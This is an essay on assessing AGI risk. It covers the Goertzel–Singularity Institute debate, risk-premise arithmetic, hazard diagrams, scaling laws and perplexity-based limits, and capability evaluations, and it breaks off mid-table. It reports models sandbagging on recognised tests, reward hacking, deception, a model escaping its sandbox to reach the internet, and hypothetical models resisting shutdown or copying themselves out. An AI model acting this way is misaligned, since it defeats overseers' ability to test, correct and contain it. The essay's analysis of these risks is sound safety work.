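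The two sides therefore disagreed most about whether a toddler-level AGI could improve itself dangerously. If it could not, studying it was the best way to learn which designs were safe. But if a hard takeoff could begin from a system that simple, the first step of Goertzel's plan might kill everyone.

### What his critics replied

Readers of LessWrong, a forum with many of the institute's supporters, discussed the post under the same title, *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)* (2010). One compared AGI with ordinary software, which nearly always has bugs in its untested parts. Developers can't safely test whether a self-improving AGI will kill everyone, so he expected bugs there. Another reader suggested that the AGI could fix its own mistakes. The first replied that it would fix only what it regarded as mistakes, and it would not regard a fault in its goals as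 one.

That reply doesn't depend on random minds, and neither does another reader's point about values. This reader worried less that a good copy of human values would drift than that programmers would never make one, because they underestimate the difficulty and settle for quick fixes. Goertzel had himself written that human values are nebulous and hard to formalise. He therefore wanted to teach them through experience, whereas his critics thought the project shouldn't start.

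Some readers looked for a compromise. One warned that too little rigour guarantees disaster and too much guarantees that a less careful project finishes first. Another proposed building capable AI systems but not letting them modify themselves until they had helped produce a proof of safety. This would have kept much of Goertzel's plan while delaying the step that frightened his critics most. It would work only if the developers could tell when a system was close to improving itself and could keep their lead over less patient rivals.

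In an early 2012 debate with Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, Goertzel complained that the institute's people kept changing their claim (Muehlhauser and Goertzel 2012, *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*). He said they would claim that an AGI without a theory of friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity, then retreat to saying that the risk was above zero and the stakes were high when he objected to their talk of random minds. His complaint is fair, because a near-certain catastrophe would justify stopping almost any project, but a risk merely above zero might not be enough to justify stopping one.

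Muehlhauser conceded that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for the Scary Idea that satisfied him, and promised to work on one. Goertzel said he would stop if someone gave him a rational argument that his work would most probably be destructive. If Goertzel meant this, a careful written argument might have influenced him more than the angry comments did.

Muehlhauser and Goertzel also disagreed about whether very intelligent systems could have very stupid goals, such as turning every molecule into an image of Mickey Mouse. Goertzel's intuition was that a highly intelligent system would be very unlikely to end up with that goal if it could revise its goals as it learned about the world. Muehlhauser thought a machine with that goal would keep it, citing Steve Omohundro's argument that advanced AIs, whatever their goals, will tend to protect those goals and improve themselves. Goertzel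 answered that this holds only where separate AIs compete for resources. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), Muehlhauser denied that the argument needs competition.

Muehlhauser's reasoning is convincing for a machine that calculates everything from one fixed goal. Goertzel doubted that any practical system works that way, because constantly calculating from explicit goals takes too much computing power, but he admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this. A commenter on their exchange thought the burden of proof lay with anyone who claims that intelligence limits a system's goals. That seems right if the claim is used as a reason to feel safe. But an assessor of a particular project can ask narrower questions about how the design stores its goals, what can change them, and whether the developers could tell if they had changed.

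Kaj Sotala's draft *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default* (2012) was one response to the challenge to write the argument down. It based the argument on a mechanism instead of a random mind. An AGI would have trouble learning to divide the world into concepts as people do, so it could misunderstand even a well-meant goal. This version was easier to test, and language models later provided a test.

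### Goertzel's answer in 2025

In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's founder, and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book claims that everyone will die if anyone uses anything like current techniques to build AI far more intelligent than people. Goertzel replied that October, in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, that they had again jumped from "we cannot rule this out" to "this will happen". He expects three things that people can control to shape an AGI: its design, who owns it, and the work it does while learning. He wants many contributors to develop and govern AGI openly, so that no single company or army decides its purpose.

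He also argued that intelligence and good values tend to go together. Mammals are generally more intelligent than reptiles and show more compassion, and humans extend compassion further than most other mammals. This is weak evidence about machines, because mammals' compassion may come from raising their young and often living in groups. A reader had made much the same point on LessWrong in 2010, writing that social animals may need empathy but nobody should expect it in an engineered intelligence.

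His remarks about design are more useful. He believes that large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can't become AGI just by getting larger. His own team is building a different system, Hyperon, designed for self-understanding and moral reflection. He thinks such a system is more likely to turn out well than one that only pursues narrow rewards, such as predicting the next word or raising a company's profit. If language models can become AGI after all, but he is right about narrow rewards, the leading developers are building the more dangerous kind of system.

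### Putting numbers on the premises

The Scary Idea depends on several premises all being true, so an assessor can examine it by giving each premise a probability and multiplying. Suppose that a catastrophe requires five things: the project reaches AGI, the AGI improves itself quickly, its goals differ from what its developers intended, it does something catastrophic in pursuit of them, and nobody stops it in time. If each has a probability of 60%, the chance of all five is about 8%. At 80% each it is about 33%, and at 90% it is about 59%. People might use "likely" for any of these probabilities, so two people who call every premise likely may still differ sevenfold in their estimates of the risk.

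The Scary Idea is about what happens if a project succeeds, and that condition is easy to forget. Imagine a critic in 2010 who was 90% sure that a successful OpenCog would end in disaster, but gave it only a 2% chance of success. For that critic, the project carried a 1.8% risk of disaster. A well-funded project with a 50% chance of success, and a 20% chance of disaster if it succeeded, would carry a 10% risk. It would be over five times as dangerous as OpenCog, even though its design sounds much safer. Fifteen years after the dispute began, Goertzel was still working towards AGI, so his critics' fears about OpenCog have so far been a false alarm, whatever one thinks of their reasoning.

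Multiplying the probabilities gives the wrong result if the assessor treats the premises as independent. Each probability should assume that the earlier premises are true. For instance, an AGI that improves itself very quickly is also harder to stop. If the first premise has a probability of 0.6 and each later one rises to 0.9 once the earlier ones hold, the result is 39% instead of 8%. Dependence can also lower the later probabilities, because early signs of danger may make people more careful. If each later premise falls to 0.4, the result is 1.5%.

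The method also leaves out every route to disaster that the assessor has not listed. For example, someone might steal the system and use it as a weapon, which requires no hard takeoff. Adding three such routes to the original 8%, each with an independent chance of 5%, raises the total to about 21%. An argument can also leave out a necessary step, which makes the estimate too high. The number of steps is also partly the assessor's choice. Ten steps at 0.9 each give 35%, so a sceptic can lower the estimate by splitting the same story into more steps without raising the probability of each one to match.

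In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated, more carefully than most, the risk by 2070 from AI systems that make plans, understand their situation and outperform the best humans at important tasks. He gave each premise of his argument a probability, assuming that the earlier premises were true.

| Carlsmith's premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| Developers become able to build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% |
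| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% |
| Some of these systems do seek power, and cause very great damage | 65% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%, and in 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. His third premise replaces the most disputed parts of the Scary Idea, the claims about random minds and proofs, with the claim that developers will find it much easier to build a misaligned system that looks good enough to use than an aligned one. An assessor can also ask whether this is true of a particular design. But his total is an estimate for the whole world and covers one route to catastrophe, so it isn't the risk from a single project.

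Another critic of Yudkowsky, writing at Econlib (2016), went through his premises and complained that he had given no unconditional probability with a time frame. The critic also thought "not automatically nice" was a flimsy reason to worry, since humans aren't automatically nice either. Asking both sides for a number and a date is useful because it prevents the retreat from "almost certain" to "above zero" that annoyed Goertzel.

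Other industries have more formal ways of handling premises that depend on one another. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) describes cross-impact analysis, in which experts estimate how likely each event is by itself and then how likely it is if each of the others occurs. Software checks whether the answers are consistent and shows which events matter most. The method can take months, and Koessler and Schuett found no studies of its accuracy. The usual simulations also concentrate on likely outcomes, so they may miss the rare disaster that people are worried about.

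The Delphi technique is a simpler option. Experts answer separately, read one another's reasons without names attached, and revise their answers over two to four rounds. This tends to produce more accurate short-term forecasts than ordinary group discussion. Koessler and Schuett know of only one study of its long-term accuracy. Participants in that study forecast whether 18 developments in American mental health care would occur over 30 years, and they were right about 14. That result is encouraging, but forecasters have far less history to go on for AGI than for mental health care.

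### Looking for hazards in a design

An assessor who can't defend any of these probabilities can still look for ways a design might fail. Koessler and Schuett recommend two fairly quick methods for this.

The fishbone method works backwards from a bad outcome. The assessor writes the outcome at the head of a diagram shaped like a fish's skeleton and draws a bone for each category of cause, such as equipment, people, procedures and management. For each category, the assessor keeps asking "how might that occur?" until the answers stop being useful. Koessler and Schuett suggest doing this for a model that avoids being shut down during a test. The model might persuade a researcher to leave it running, which belongs under "people", or there might be a gap between shifts when nobody is watching, which belongs under "procedures".

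A bow tie diagram puts the bad event in the middle, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. The assessor writes the controls that should prevent the event between it and its causes, and the controls that should limit the damage between it and its consequences. More detailed versions also list what could make each control fail. Koessler and Schuett sketch one for a model that copies itself during or just after training. The table below adapts it to Goertzel's toddler, where the central event is the toddler running on machines outside the team's control.

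| Side of the bow tie | What might happen | Possible control | Weakness in the 2010 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | The program spreads to more machines | No outside connection; two people must approve each new machine | The software already runs across many machines, and the team can add more as needed |
| Cause | It persuades a tester to give it access | No tester can grant access alone | People who have taught a "child" for years may trust it |
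| Cause | An outsider takes the system | Keep the code and trained copies private | The code is open to everyone |
| Consequence | Copies survive a shutdown | Automatic searches for copies | Nobody may know how many copies exist |
| Consequence | Nobody notices the escape | Alarms, and a rehearsed emergency plan | The 33 posts include two software testers but no one for security |

Drawing up this table requires no opinion about random minds, and Goertzel could have answered every row in 2010. He and his critics agreed that malicious people might take an early AGI, yet the design was public. He could have defended this by saying that openness brings in more people to find faults, as he argued again in 2025. He might also have said that the whole team would attend to safety, since he told his readers that ethics needed extremely careful attention throughout the project. An assessor could then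 have asked who on the team had the authority to turn the system off.

Koessler and Schuett acknowledge that both diagrams have limits. They show a disaster as a simple chain of causes, so they are poorly suited to problems like a race between developers. They also tend to help people organise what they already know, and may not reveal anything new. An AGI project's controls may also fail together, because a system clever enough to persuade a tester might get past the alarms too. Five controls on a diagram may therefore give little more protection than one. A bow tie can contribute to a safety case, the structured argument that a step is acceptably safe, but it can't show that an untested control will work.

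### Which predictions have come true

The dispute was about hypothetical systems. Some of its claims can now be checked against evidence from existing systems, which are mostly large neural networks, a kind of design that neither side had much in mind in 2010.

The least accurate assumption has been that an AGI would resemble a mind chosen at random. Present-day models learn from an enormous amount of human writing and handle human concepts, including moral ones, far better than one would expect from Sotala's draft. Goertzel was right that developers would start from something human. But a model can know what people value without acting on it, and GPT-6.1 Astra's greater deceptiveness is some evidence against Goertzel's belief that better values come with greater intelligence.

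The warning about quick fixes has held up well. Reward hacking closely resembles what Goertzel's critics expected from programmers who tried to write down human values. The consequences so far have been much milder than the fourth premise suggests, since models with visibly imperfect goals have been useful to many people. Goertzel can reasonably count this as evidence that human values are robust, though his critics can reply that fragility was always supposed to matter most once a system is too powerful to correct.

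*AI risk*, a later summary of the critics' case on LessWrong, predicts that a dangerous AI would want to seem safe in any controlled training setting. Bengio and colleagues report evidence that models increasingly recognise tests and sometimes underperform on them, which gives this prediction some support. These results show that models can mislead their testers, though not that any model has hidden a long-term plan. They still weaken Goertzel's proposal to learn about an AGI's ethics by watching it when it is young.

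Isolation has also proved less reliable than one reader hoped when defending Goertzel in 2010. The reader argued that an AGI inside a virtual world could do no harm in the real one. In September 2026, an OpenAI model was able to reach the internet during training without superhuman intelligence, because the people who set up its sandbox had made a mistake.

Nothing like a hard takeoff had happened by late 2026. Models had improved over years and through ever larger training runs, which fits Goertzel's expectation of a gradual path. But he placed the danger of a takeoff after human-level intelligence, so he would expect gradual progress up to that level even if a takeoff came later. OpenAI's surprise at its own models' new abilities bears out his suspicion that general intelligence would be hard to predict. That is a problem both for his plan and for his critics' hopes of a proof, because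 lessons from an early AGI may not apply to a more advanced one.

Developers have in effect followed the first half of Goertzel's plan. They built early systems without any proof of safety, and most of what anyone knows about reward hacking or deception in AI comes from studying those systems. His last step was for humanity to then stop and decide together what to do next. He did not say who would arrange this, and in 2026 companies and governments were still arguing about whether to slow down at all.

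## Predicting a system's abilities before it is trained

Neither Goertzel nor his critics could calculate what OpenCog would be able to do. Developers of language models can calculate fairly accurately how well a planned model will predict text. An assessor would rather know whether the model could hack into a bank or run its own research, but nobody has a dependable way to predict those abilities from the text-prediction forecast.

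### Loss, perplexity and the scaling law

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text it gives every possible next token a probability. Cross-entropy loss scores these predictions against the tokens that actually follow. For a text of T tokens it is

L = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T) / T,

where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the correct first token, p₂ to the correct second token, and so on. A model that was certain of every token and always right would have a loss of 0. With natural logarithms, perplexity is e to the power L. Suppose a model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its loss is 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, so it is about as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. Log-perplexity is another name for the loss.

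In 2020 the physicist Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed that loss falls along a smooth curve as models, datasets and computing budgets grow. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known formula for this "scaling law" in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers find the other constants by fitting the formula to smaller runs. With Hoffmann's constants, the formula predicts a loss of 2.58 for a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, and 1.94 for one with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens.

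If a developer increases parameters and data together, the simpler formula L = E + k/C^b works nearly as well. Here C is the computing power used in training, and E, k and b are unknown constants, so three small runs are enough for a rough forecast. For example, the runs might use 1, 10 and 100 units of computing power and reach losses of 2.70, 2.40 and 2.19. The first tenfold increase lowered the loss by 0.30 and the second by 0.21, which is 70% as much. If each further tenfold increase lowers the loss by 70% as much as the one before, the next two will lower it by about 0.15 and 0.10. A run of 10,000 units should therefore reach a loss of about 1.94.

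Small errors in the runs become larger errors in the forecast. If the middle run had come out at 2.41, the same method would forecast 1.90. Developers therefore use many small runs. For example, OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the model's computing power (GPT-4 Technical Report, 2023).

The forecast assumes that the large run will use the same methods as the small ones. New methods can lower the curve, and that is probably part of what happened at OpenAI in 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examine the company's figures for 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and to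 a smaller extent to AI's contribution to the work.

### What OpenAI's figures measure

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki published prediction errors from OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, ranging from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for recent models. These are log-perplexities, measured on code from OpenAI's own codebase that the models had not trained on. Code is more predictable than ordinary prose, so these numbers are not comparable with the 1.94 in the example above.

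Converting these figures to plain perplexity requires knowing the base of the logarithm. With natural logarithms, the usual choice in machine learning, 0.99 is a perplexity of 2.69 and 0.76 is 2.14. In base 2, they would be 1.99 and 1.69. It is safer to compare the original figures with one another.

The 0.76 figure is for the model that changed Pachocki's expectations. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year, and after it upgraded to this model, solutions began to arrive one after another. He thinks the same could happen in research on pretraining as soon as 2027. He expects the next new abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70. Getting there from 0.76 would take five or six months at the recent pace, or about three years at the pace of 2022 to 2025.

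In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement, and that OpenAI has acknowledged having little test data. Another concern is that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Thezvi considers an artefact possible but unlikely.

### Why particular abilities are harder to predict

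Loss is an average over a huge number of tokens, so it is smooth but hides rare skills. If one token in 100,000 depends on some dangerous piece of knowledge, and a model that learns it cuts its loss on those tokens from 5 to 1, its average loss falls by 0.00004. OpenAI's loss curve has lately fallen about ten times that much every day, so nobody would notice the change.

Tasks with many steps create another difficulty. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete a ten-step task about 11% of the time. At 95% per step it will succeed about 60% of the time, and at 99% about 90%. Accuracy on each step may improve gradually, but anyone who records only finished tasks will see performance go from nearly useless to reliable within a few models.

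In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. They listed dozens of examples, including some arithmetic tasks. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of these abilities only seemed to appear suddenly because of how the tests were scored. Tests that gave no credit for nearly correct answers showed sudden jumps, but most of the jumps became smooth curves when the researchers gave the same answers partial credit.

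Schaeffer's explanation is probably right for many of the examples, but smooth growth in skill can still produce a real jump in completed hacking attacks. An attack can fail entirely if one step fails, just as a burglar who opens nine of ten locks gets nothing. An assessor should therefore measure progress on the separate steps, which can give a warning while the rate of complete success is still close to zero.

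Several groups have since forecast results on particular tasks. Before GPT-4 had finished training, OpenAI predicted how often it would solve certain programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth as much computing power. The predictions were largely right, but they left out the 15 hardest problems. For Llama 3 in 2024, Meta first forecast the loss on the correct answers to a science test, then used older models to convert that loss into a score. The predicted score was slightly too low. Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) trained small models directly on a task to bring out the ability early. In some cases, they could then predict when it would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing power.

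These are real successes, but they all concern tasks that researchers already had in mind and could score. A member of the team that built GPT-4.5, quoted in the notes *GPT 4.5*, called test loss predictable but said that lower loss brings greater intelligence in "intangible, amazing, mysterious ways". Before training begins, anyone assessing a planned run can reasonably ask the developer for a written forecast of the model's loss and its scores on named dangerous tasks. If the developer's last three forecasts were badly wrong, the assessor has a reason to distrust the new one.

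### Pachocki's proposal for common limits

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit, based on log-perplexity and other measurements, that none of them will pass until they can monitor AI well enough. He would define "well enough" by a concrete achievement, such as a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Once developers had met that condition, they would set a second limit, and so on.

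Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, immediately backed the idea and called the essay "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile", according to The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a joint statement on 30 November. In it, OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ" and asks for limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, even if the AI is perfectly aligned. The limits could rise as safety methods improve.

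Perplexity cannot measure intelligence relative to people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were worse at predicting the next token than even fairly small language models. By this measure AI passed humans years ago, so a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence would need a different measure.

The first of four weaknesses Pachocki concedes is that companies use different test data. Their tokenizers also differ, which alone can change the result. If a model's total loss on a passage is 6, its loss per token is 0.6 when the tokenizer splits the passage into ten tokens and 0.4 when it splits it into fifteen. Dividing the loss by the number of bytes in the text solves the tokenizer problem. Microsoft has shown that a comparison is possible by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data, with OpenAI's permission and the same tokenizer. The result was 0.819. Larsen,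 Lifland and Westover think an independent body could fairly easily prepare a shared dataset (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

The lowest possible loss is also unknown. If the minimum for OpenAI's data is 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the avoidable loss. If the minimum is 0.30, the same step removes only 17%. Pachocki expects small reductions near the minimum to bring larger leaps in intelligence, so equal steps on this scale may not be equally dangerous. He also acknowledges that perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about.

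His other concession, the most damaging, is that longer reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity at all. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with figures that clearly show the problem. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports the figures, which are scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combination of many tests of ability.

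| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objects to basing a limit on loss, though he still considers loss an excellent research tool. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly the same loss, while their scores rose from 130 to 140. Kaplan also published Anthropic's loss curve, but only its shape can be compared with OpenAI's, because the two companies use different data and units (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

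Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining might lead developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, where faulty rewards can teach a model to cheat. That would move work from the more predictable stage of training to the one that has caused more trouble. But he concedes that a stronger pretrained model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which makes it harder to monitor. This supports Pachocki's position, and it suggests that loss may be a better sign of how hard a model will be to monitor than of how capable it will be.

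Developers could also cheat. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing that letter, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would catch this trick, but might miss a subtler one or struggle to say whether an unusual training method counted as cheating. Under a limit, companies would also keep finding better algorithms that they couldn't yet use. A thief might steal these, or the companies might all use them at once when the limit ended.

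Larsen and colleagues nevertheless favour the proposal, preferably with an independent judge and a restriction on research into better algorithms. They are right that an incomplete limit can still give people more time. Its value depends a good deal on whether developers treat it as one limit among several or as proof that they have done enough.

### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers have mostly used a cruder measure, the number of arithmetic operations in training. For a typical language model, this is about six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A model with one trillion parameters would reach 10²⁶ operations after about 17 trillion tokens. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above that figure. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also use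 10²⁶. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk".

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer can calculate before training whether a system will exceed it. The developer has to plan for the chips and electricity, and an inspector can check whether they exist. The calculation doesn't require a theory of intelligence or a forecast of the system's abilities.

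Better algorithms weaken the threshold because they let a developer get the same result with less computing power. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. If it halves every eight months, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 would need about 4 × 10²⁴ three years later, which is below even the European threshold. If it halves every fourteen months, the model would need 1.7 × 10²⁵.

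Kaplan's disclosures suggest that this erosion is well advanced. IT之家 reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and many used far fewer. A strict reading of the American thresholds might therefore exclude most models from one of the two or three leading developers. Anthropic could still fall under a law because of one larger model, and regulators may count later training differently than the company does.

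A threshold that fell automatically each year would keep up better, but lawmakers would have to guess the rate in advance, and guessing half the true rate would matter within a few years. They would also have to decide how to treat distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a large one's answers and gets much of the large model's ability at a fraction of the cost. One METR employee, writing in a personal capacity and quoted by thezvi, prefers perplexity to compute alone, roughly because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

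### Where a ban could draw the line

The novelist Karl von Wendt, who writes about the dangers of AI, has argued for agreed "red lines" that no developer may cross, to prevent AI that people cannot control. The idea is appealing because it lets people act together without settling every argument about alignment. However, someone still has to define the lines, and developers must be able to tell when they are about to cross one.

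The rule "Nobody may build AGI" fails this test because people disagree about what counts as AGI, and a developer would learn that it had broken the rule only after building the system. "Nobody may build uncontrollable AI" is closer to what the critics fear but has the same problem. The other candidate rules are easier to check but less directly related to the danger.

| Possible line | Earliest time to check it | Main weakness |
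|---|---|---|
| Operations used in training | Before the run | Better algorithms make it too lenient |
| Forecast loss | Before the run | Misses gains from later training |
| Score on a named dangerous task | During training | The ability already exists |
| AI developing its successor without human oversight | During internal use | The developer decides what counts as oversight |

A sensible drafter would probably combine several of these. The law could require a forecast of loss and abilities for any run above a modest compute threshold, and forbid a run whose forecast was above a stated level until the developer met some safety requirement. Tests on checkpoints could then stop a run that did better than expected. The limit should include a margin for error. If forecasts of loss are commonly wrong by 0.02 and the danger is thought to begin at 0.70, the law should set the limit at 0.72. At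 OpenAI's recent pace, a developer would reach that limit about seven weeks sooner.

Another possibility is to limit the speed of progress. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggests that governments or developers might agree on a maximum yearly growth in AI capability. The main advantage of such a limit is that nobody would have to work out which level of capability is dangerous. But it would eventually permit any level, so it can only supplement a ban.

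The fourth row of the table is closest to what the companies now say they want to avoid. Kaplan writes that people must not allow AI to improve itself recursively without human oversight. Anthropic has said it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research meant to make later models more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that, because safety work is exempt, the company itself decides which research the wait applies to. The objection is fair, and it would apply to nearly any red line that depends on how a developer uses its model.

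### How to tell that a project is near AGI

The popular measure of progress is METR's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model can complete with 50% success. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that this rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The 12-hour estimate has an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

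A longer time horizon would not show that AGI had arrived either, because METR's tasks have clear goals and checkable answers. Much office work depends on other people, changes along the way and ends with disagreement about whether it was done well. A model might complete a week of well-defined programming work and still be a poor manager. Even so, a project whose models reliably finish well-defined tasks is much closer to AGI than one whose models can't, and by late 2026 the leading developers' models no longer failed any such tasks.

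The pace of a developer's own research may be a better sign. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, summarises METR's investigation of how much Anthropic's AI systems were speeding up its work. METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research and found no bottleneck that would stop it from increasing. Thezvi says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

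That extrapolation may be unreliable, because a doubling is possible while AI still lacks important abilities. Suppose AI makes 80% of a team's work ten times faster and does nothing for the rest. The work then takes 28% as long, a speed-up of about 3.6 times. Even if the AI did its 80% instantly, the team could work at most five times as fast. The remaining 20% might be deciding which experiments are worth running, which could stay difficult for AI for years. But a single better model might also be able to do it, and the limit would then disappear quickly, with little warning in the earlier figures.

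An assessor should therefore ask what people at the project still have to do. If they correct the AI's work every few hours, AGI as defined here is probably not imminent. If they hand over whole research projects and mostly accept the results, AGI may be very close, whatever the project's loss curve looks like. Amodei wrote on 30 November 2026 that AI cannot yet build its own successor but may be able to in the near future. Outsiders struggle to check such statements. Even METR's published report on Anthropic leaves out some findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk, including the analysis of bottlenecks.

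## Testing prototypes and partly trained models

Once a project has a prototype or a checkpoint, an assessor no longer has to rely on forecasts alone. Testers can run a dangerous-capability evaluation, which measures whether the model can do something that could cause severe harm. They can't safely let it attempt the harm itself, so they give it a safer task and infer from the result what else it could do.

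### From a threat to a score

Testers start by describing a threat, including who would use the model and how it would help them. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a draft policy that developers can adapt, lists assistance with chemical and biological weapons, advanced hacking, and automated AI research. For biological weapons, the threat might be that a model lets untrained people do work that now requires a specialist.

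The testers then choose a proxy task, which is harmless but needs some of the same skills, such as answering questions about ordinary laboratory procedures. METR wants the proxy to be a prerequisite for the dangerous ability, so that a model that fails it very likely lacks the ability. Passing is much weaker evidence that the model has the ability, because someone who understands a procedure may still be unable to carry it out.

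A model's failure on a test is good evidence that it lacks a dangerous ability only if the testers tried hard to draw out its best performance, which researchers call elicitation. METR's standard is the effort that a malicious person with full access to the model might make. This could include training it further on the task, giving it software tools, or having several copies work together. Repeated attempts also matter. A model that succeeds at a hacking task 5% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts, and one success may be all an attacker needs.

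A model's test score means little without a comparison. On one set of laboratory tasks that METR cites, experts averaged 38%, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 20% and its later model o1 scored 33%. A better but more expensive method is to have non-experts attempt a task with and without the model and measure how much it helps them. Bengio and colleagues warn that models can often answer multiple-choice questions correctly through shortcuts, which inflates their scores.

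Finally, the testers compare the score with a capability threshold. Capability thresholds are the most common kind in developers' safety policies, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), although ability is only an indirect measure of risk. Developers don't always say what score would cross the threshold, as in Anthropic's biological tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, its most capable model of November 2026. Participants worked with the model for up to 16 hours on one of two scientific tasks, and 27 of the 32 said they could not have finished in time without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how original its ideas were.

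Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its second biological threshold. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but wanted to know what numbers would have led to the opposite decision. It is reasonable to ask any developer for those numbers, preferably before the test.

### When to test, and how much margin to leave

Thorough evaluations are expensive, so METR's template excuses developers whose models are well behind the leaders. Such a developer runs cheap tests and moves to the full evaluation if any of three things happens:

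- The model reaches the General Capability Threshold, a set score on any of several tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming.
- It reaches a Pre-Hazard Threshold on a cheap test related to weapons, hacking or AI research.
- The developer gives it special training on chemical or biological data.

General ability is a sensible trigger because a model that is poor at everything is unlikely to be good at planning an attack. The condition about data covers the main exception, a specialised model that is dangerous in one field and useless elsewhere. METR doesn't specify the threshold scores, but suggests setting those for general ability below what the best models of early 2024 achieved. Models that anyone can download have since passed that level, so a small developer that builds on one would need the full evaluation immediately. This is inconvenient but right, because the danger depends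 on the model, not the size of the company.

The developer must then repeat the full evaluation for any model with at least four times the "effective compute" of the last one it evaluated. Effective compute counts better algorithms as extra computing power. If it grows tenfold a year, a fourfold increase takes about seven months. METR also requires an evaluation at least every six months, because developers can improve a finished model with better tools and instructions. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) adds that the timing should depend on the kind of risk and how easily the developer could reverse a deployment.

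A model can become more capable between two tests, so the score that triggers action has to be lower than the score at which danger begins. METR asks developers to publish both an "early warning threshold", below which they are confident the model lacks the dangerous ability, and their best estimate of how a dangerous model would score. The difference between the two is the safety margin. METR gives no formula for it, but a simple one would be

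margin = g(t + r) + e + m,

where g is the monthly growth in the score, t the number of months between tests, r the number of months the developer needs to respond, e the likely gain from better elicitation, and m the measurement error.

Suppose danger begins at a score of 60, better elicitation could add 8 points, and the measurement could be wrong by 5. The developer needs a month to respond, roughly the four weeks that METR's template allows for confirming that security is adequate before development must halt. The early warning threshold would then be:

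| Growth in score | Tests every 3 months | Tests every 6 months |
|---|---|---|
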